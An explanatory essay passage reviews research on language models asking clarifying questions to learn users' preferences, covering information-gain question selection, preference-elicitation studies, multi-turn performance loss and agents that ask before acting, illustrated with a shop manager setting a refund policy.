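Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* the question, *o* the answer, and *U*(*y*) how much the user values the result *y*.

Suppose the model is 90% sure that the manager refuses late requests that include photos, and a wrong guess would cost the shop £1,500 a month. Asking her gives only 0.47 bits of information but saves an expected £150 a month. Asking whether replies should start with "Hello" or "Dear" might give a full bit but save nothing.

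### The first experiments

Li and colleagues tested whether a language model could ask useful questions without making such a calculation. They prompted GPT-4 to ask whatever would reveal the most about what the person wanted.

The researchers recruited 388 people and assigned each person one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. GPT-4 questioned others in one of three ways: it invented cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. For the articles subject only, two more groups labelled existing articles. The researchers chose these at random for one group and for variety for the other. Each group had between 19 and 31 people, and everyone had five minutes.

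Some of the questions were quite specific. GPT-4 asked one participant whether it was ethical to steal bread if you could afford it but the shop was closed. The participant said no, because the thief would damage the shop.

Afterwards, participants judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written or answered and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. If it estimated 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2. The researchers measured how much this score exceeded GPT-4's score without any information about the person. A time-weighted measure also gave more credit for improvements early in the five minutes.

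The questions beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-weighted measure. (It isn't clear how the researchers counted ten settings, since three kinds of question and three subjects would make nine.) Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on every subject, though not significantly for bread. Li and colleagues found significant advantages over the older methods only for articles and email addresses. All three kinds of question were significantly better than knowing nothing about the person for articles and bread, but only the invented cases were for email addresses.

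Participants generally found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or say yes or no.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants wrote rules that contradicted their later judgements. One required .com or co.uk and then accepted an address ending in .edu, which GPT-4 would have got wrong by following the rule.

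These results show that having the model ask questions can work better than someone's first attempt at a prompt. The writers never saw what GPT-4 did with their paragraphs, so they couldn't revise them. The shop's manager would test her prompt on old requests and revise it, which takes longer than five minutes but should give a better prompt.

### Keeping track of the answers

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used expected information gain to choose the questions. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person prefers:

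1. GPT-4 lists ten features that could matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A program creates a large set of imaginary readers, each of whom gives every feature a different weight. The weights vary most for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The program considers every choice between two articles with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
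4. GPT-4 turns the choice into a plain question and invents an example article for each option.
5. When the person answers, the program gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would probably have chosen the same article. It then draws a new set of readers similar to those and repeats the process from step 3.

After a person chooses between two articles, the update uses the Bradley-Terry formula from preference training to reweight the imaginary readers. A reader who scores the chosen article one point above the other then counts 2.7 times as much as a reader who scores it one point below.

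The researchers gave each version of the system to about 40 people and tested its predictions on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN learned people's preferences best when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. The predictions were worse when GPT-4 made them from the same answers, which suggests that GPT-4 was poor at tracking how much each feature mattered. GPT-4 predicted much better from answers to its own open-ended questions, though still less well than the full OPEN system.

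Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features directly. These rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. The manager might similarly know that the date matters more than the price but be unable to say how much more. Choosing between pairs of requests could then express her policy better than writing it down. But the study covered only news articles, and OPEN could not add a feature that GPT-4 had left out at the start.

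### When the specification arrives in pieces

When a model asks questions, it receives the specification a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models perform poorly when this happens. The researchers took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user, played by another model, revealed at most one piece per turn. A maths problem might start with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and the user would reveal later how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

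Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the models got an instruction one piece at a time than when they got it all at once. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since models given all the pieces together in a list did about 95% as well as with the original.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. The researchers attribute this partly to models guessing the missing details, proposing a full answer too early and then relying on that answer after the user has corrected it. For example, if a customer says she wants to return a lamp, the assistant might draft an approval. When she adds that the lamp came 45 days ago, it might edit the draft instead of reconsidering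 whether to approve the return.

The simulated user kept supplying information whether or not the model asked for it, and nobody told the models that the first message would be incomplete. The experiment therefore measures the models' default behaviour. A model told to ask questions before answering might do better.

Restating all the information at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%. Presenting the same information in a single list at the start raised the score to 90.9%. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to have the model summarise everything they have said, then paste the summary into a new conversation. Li and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem in a similar way, because GPT-4 made its predictions after the questions had ended, from a single prompt containing the whole transcript.

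Newer models have the same weakness. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% to 48.5% on the same benchmark, and that the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 also had the problem.

### Agents that ask before they act

An agent that guesses wrongly can do a lot of work before anyone notices. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports to leave out certain kinds of information, such as error messages. The share of bugs that a coding agent fixed fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

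They then had a separate model ask questions before the agent started work. As in the earlier *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a simulated user answered from the complete report. These are the results on 250 of the incomplete reports:

| Who asked | Questions per report | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
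| Nobody, but with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model, with 8 billion weights, matched GPT-5's success rate to within three reports while asking about two-fifths fewer questions. The researchers rewarded it for avoiding generic questions and ones the report already answered, for choosing questions the user could answer, and for asking about the kinds of information most closely associated with success.

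Even so, only about 37% of either model's questions could be answered from the complete report. A user can say which version of Python she has installed, but probably not in what order the program's internal parts run. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt by filling the context with useless text. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than this weaker version's, yet they raised success to 29.6%.

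Models also differ in how readily they ask questions. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with incomplete instructions and had a second model look for faults in their questions. In trials where the agents asked anything, the second model judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much 38% of the time, while Google's Gemini models asked too little 31% of the time. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. The simulated user could supply all the missing information, but the agents still did worse than they did with complete instructions.

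Prompting alone may not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning, with one reward for recognising when a request is ambiguous and another for asking a helpful question. The second reward is the amount by which the user's reply raises the log-probability of the correct answer. If the manager's reply raises the probability of the right refund decision from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar measure for agents that call tools.

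Computing such a reward requires knowing the right answer, so researchers usually take a complete specification and hide part of it, as M R and colleagues did with detailed descriptions of photographs. They hid up to 15 details, had Qwen3-8B question a simulated user, and rewarded the model for the share of hidden details in its final description. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When neither model could ask questions, the trained one recovered no more details than the original, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from better guessing.

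Unlike most of this research, their study also tested the trained model with real users. Each of 76 people tried to recreate six photographs with an image generator. For each photograph, they wrote a description and then answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15. The model then wrote the final description for the generator, which they did not see. These are the averages per photograph:

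| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People saved time and produced pictures closer to the photograph, though they read and wrote more. The similarity gains are numerically small, on a scale that ends at 1, and M R and colleagues acknowledge that the gains don't show whether people were more satisfied with the pictures. Participants left out details that the questions brought up, even though they could look at the photograph the whole time, so it is hard to state what one wants even when one can see it.

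When the trained model could choose when to stop questioning simulated users, it usually asked too few questions and recovered less of the missing information.

### When to stop asking

The simplest drawback of asking is that it takes up the manager's time. If her assistant handles a thousand requests a day and asks her about 5% of them, at a minute each, she spends 50 minutes a day answering. She could save most of that time by turning each answer into a rule, so that she answers each kind of question only once, but then the prompt grows and the assistant may start to follow some rules at the expense of others. She needs an assistant that avoids both asking too much and failing to escalate a problem, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a test, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for either.

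*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three ways an assistant can respond to a vague request: it can ask, state an assumption and carry on, or fail to notice the problem. Stating an assumption is often the best choice when someone wants a complaint letter, since she will read the draft anyway and can correct it. It is much less useful for refund decisions that nobody reads.

### Questions that shape the answer

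A question such as "You'd refuse a late request, wouldn't you?" invites a yes. Even a neutral question reflects what the model already considers possible. A model that is 99% sure of the date rule expects to learn only 0.08 bits by asking about photos, so the owner of the unusual shop that decides by photo may never get the chance to correct it. If the model hasn't thought of a rule, calculating information gain won't lead it to ask about that rule. One participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions ignored much of what they had said, as though the chatbot had its own "agenda". The manager should at least be able to say what the questions missed.

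Being asked may also change what people want. To check, Li and colleagues compared the later judgements of people who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small, and the comparison would miss changes that cancelled each other out.

The manager has no view on the day-31 blender until someone mentions it, so she decides on the spot. That isn't necessarily bad, since somebody has to decide, but she might be more generous if the question describes a disappointed customer than if it mentions the cost to the shop. If so, the model would be wrong to treat her first answer as a preference she had all along. She could check her answer against a few similar cases, worded differently, before making it a rule. Training with a simulated user who has a hidden but complete specification can't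 teach a model to handle this, because that user's wishes never change.

### Who can answer

An assistant can't learn from a person what that person doesn't know. If it asks the manager whether a scorched kettle is dangerous, she may guess, and the assistant may treat her guess as an instruction. It should ask her instead who could inspect the kettle. The customer can't judge the danger either, but she can say whether the kettle still switches on.

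It also matters who has the right to answer. When someone wants article recommendations, only her own taste counts. But a shop's refund policy applies to every customer, and most customers would presumably choose a more generous one than the shop can afford. The shop's assistant should therefore ask customers for facts, such as when a blender broke, and ask the manager about the rules.

Developers of general chatbots have a harder problem, because they make choices for millions of people who disagree. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, participants' answers to each test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77–23 split. So interviewing one person would be a poor way to find out what the others wanted. Interviewing thousands would reveal the disagreements, but someone would still have to decide whether to follow the majority, let users choose or set a rule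 that some of them dislike.

### What happens to the answers

The answers still have to reach the model through a prompt or training. Li and colleagues put the whole transcript in GPT-4's prompt. The manager could instead have the model turn her answers into a one-page policy, which she could check for mistakes and use as a prompt or as the basis for training data. If she judged cases the model invented, her judgments are labelled examples. They are probably more useful than a random sample from her archive, because the model generated each case to resolve an uncertainty about what she wants. OPEN is a partial exception. A separate statistical model stores the preferences and makes the predictions, but GPT-4 still has to identify the features of each article.

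The model's questions can therefore replace much of the work of drafting a policy or choosing examples, but they don't replace prompting or fine-tuning. The manager still needs new requests to test the finished assistant, because the assistant already has her answers to the interview cases.
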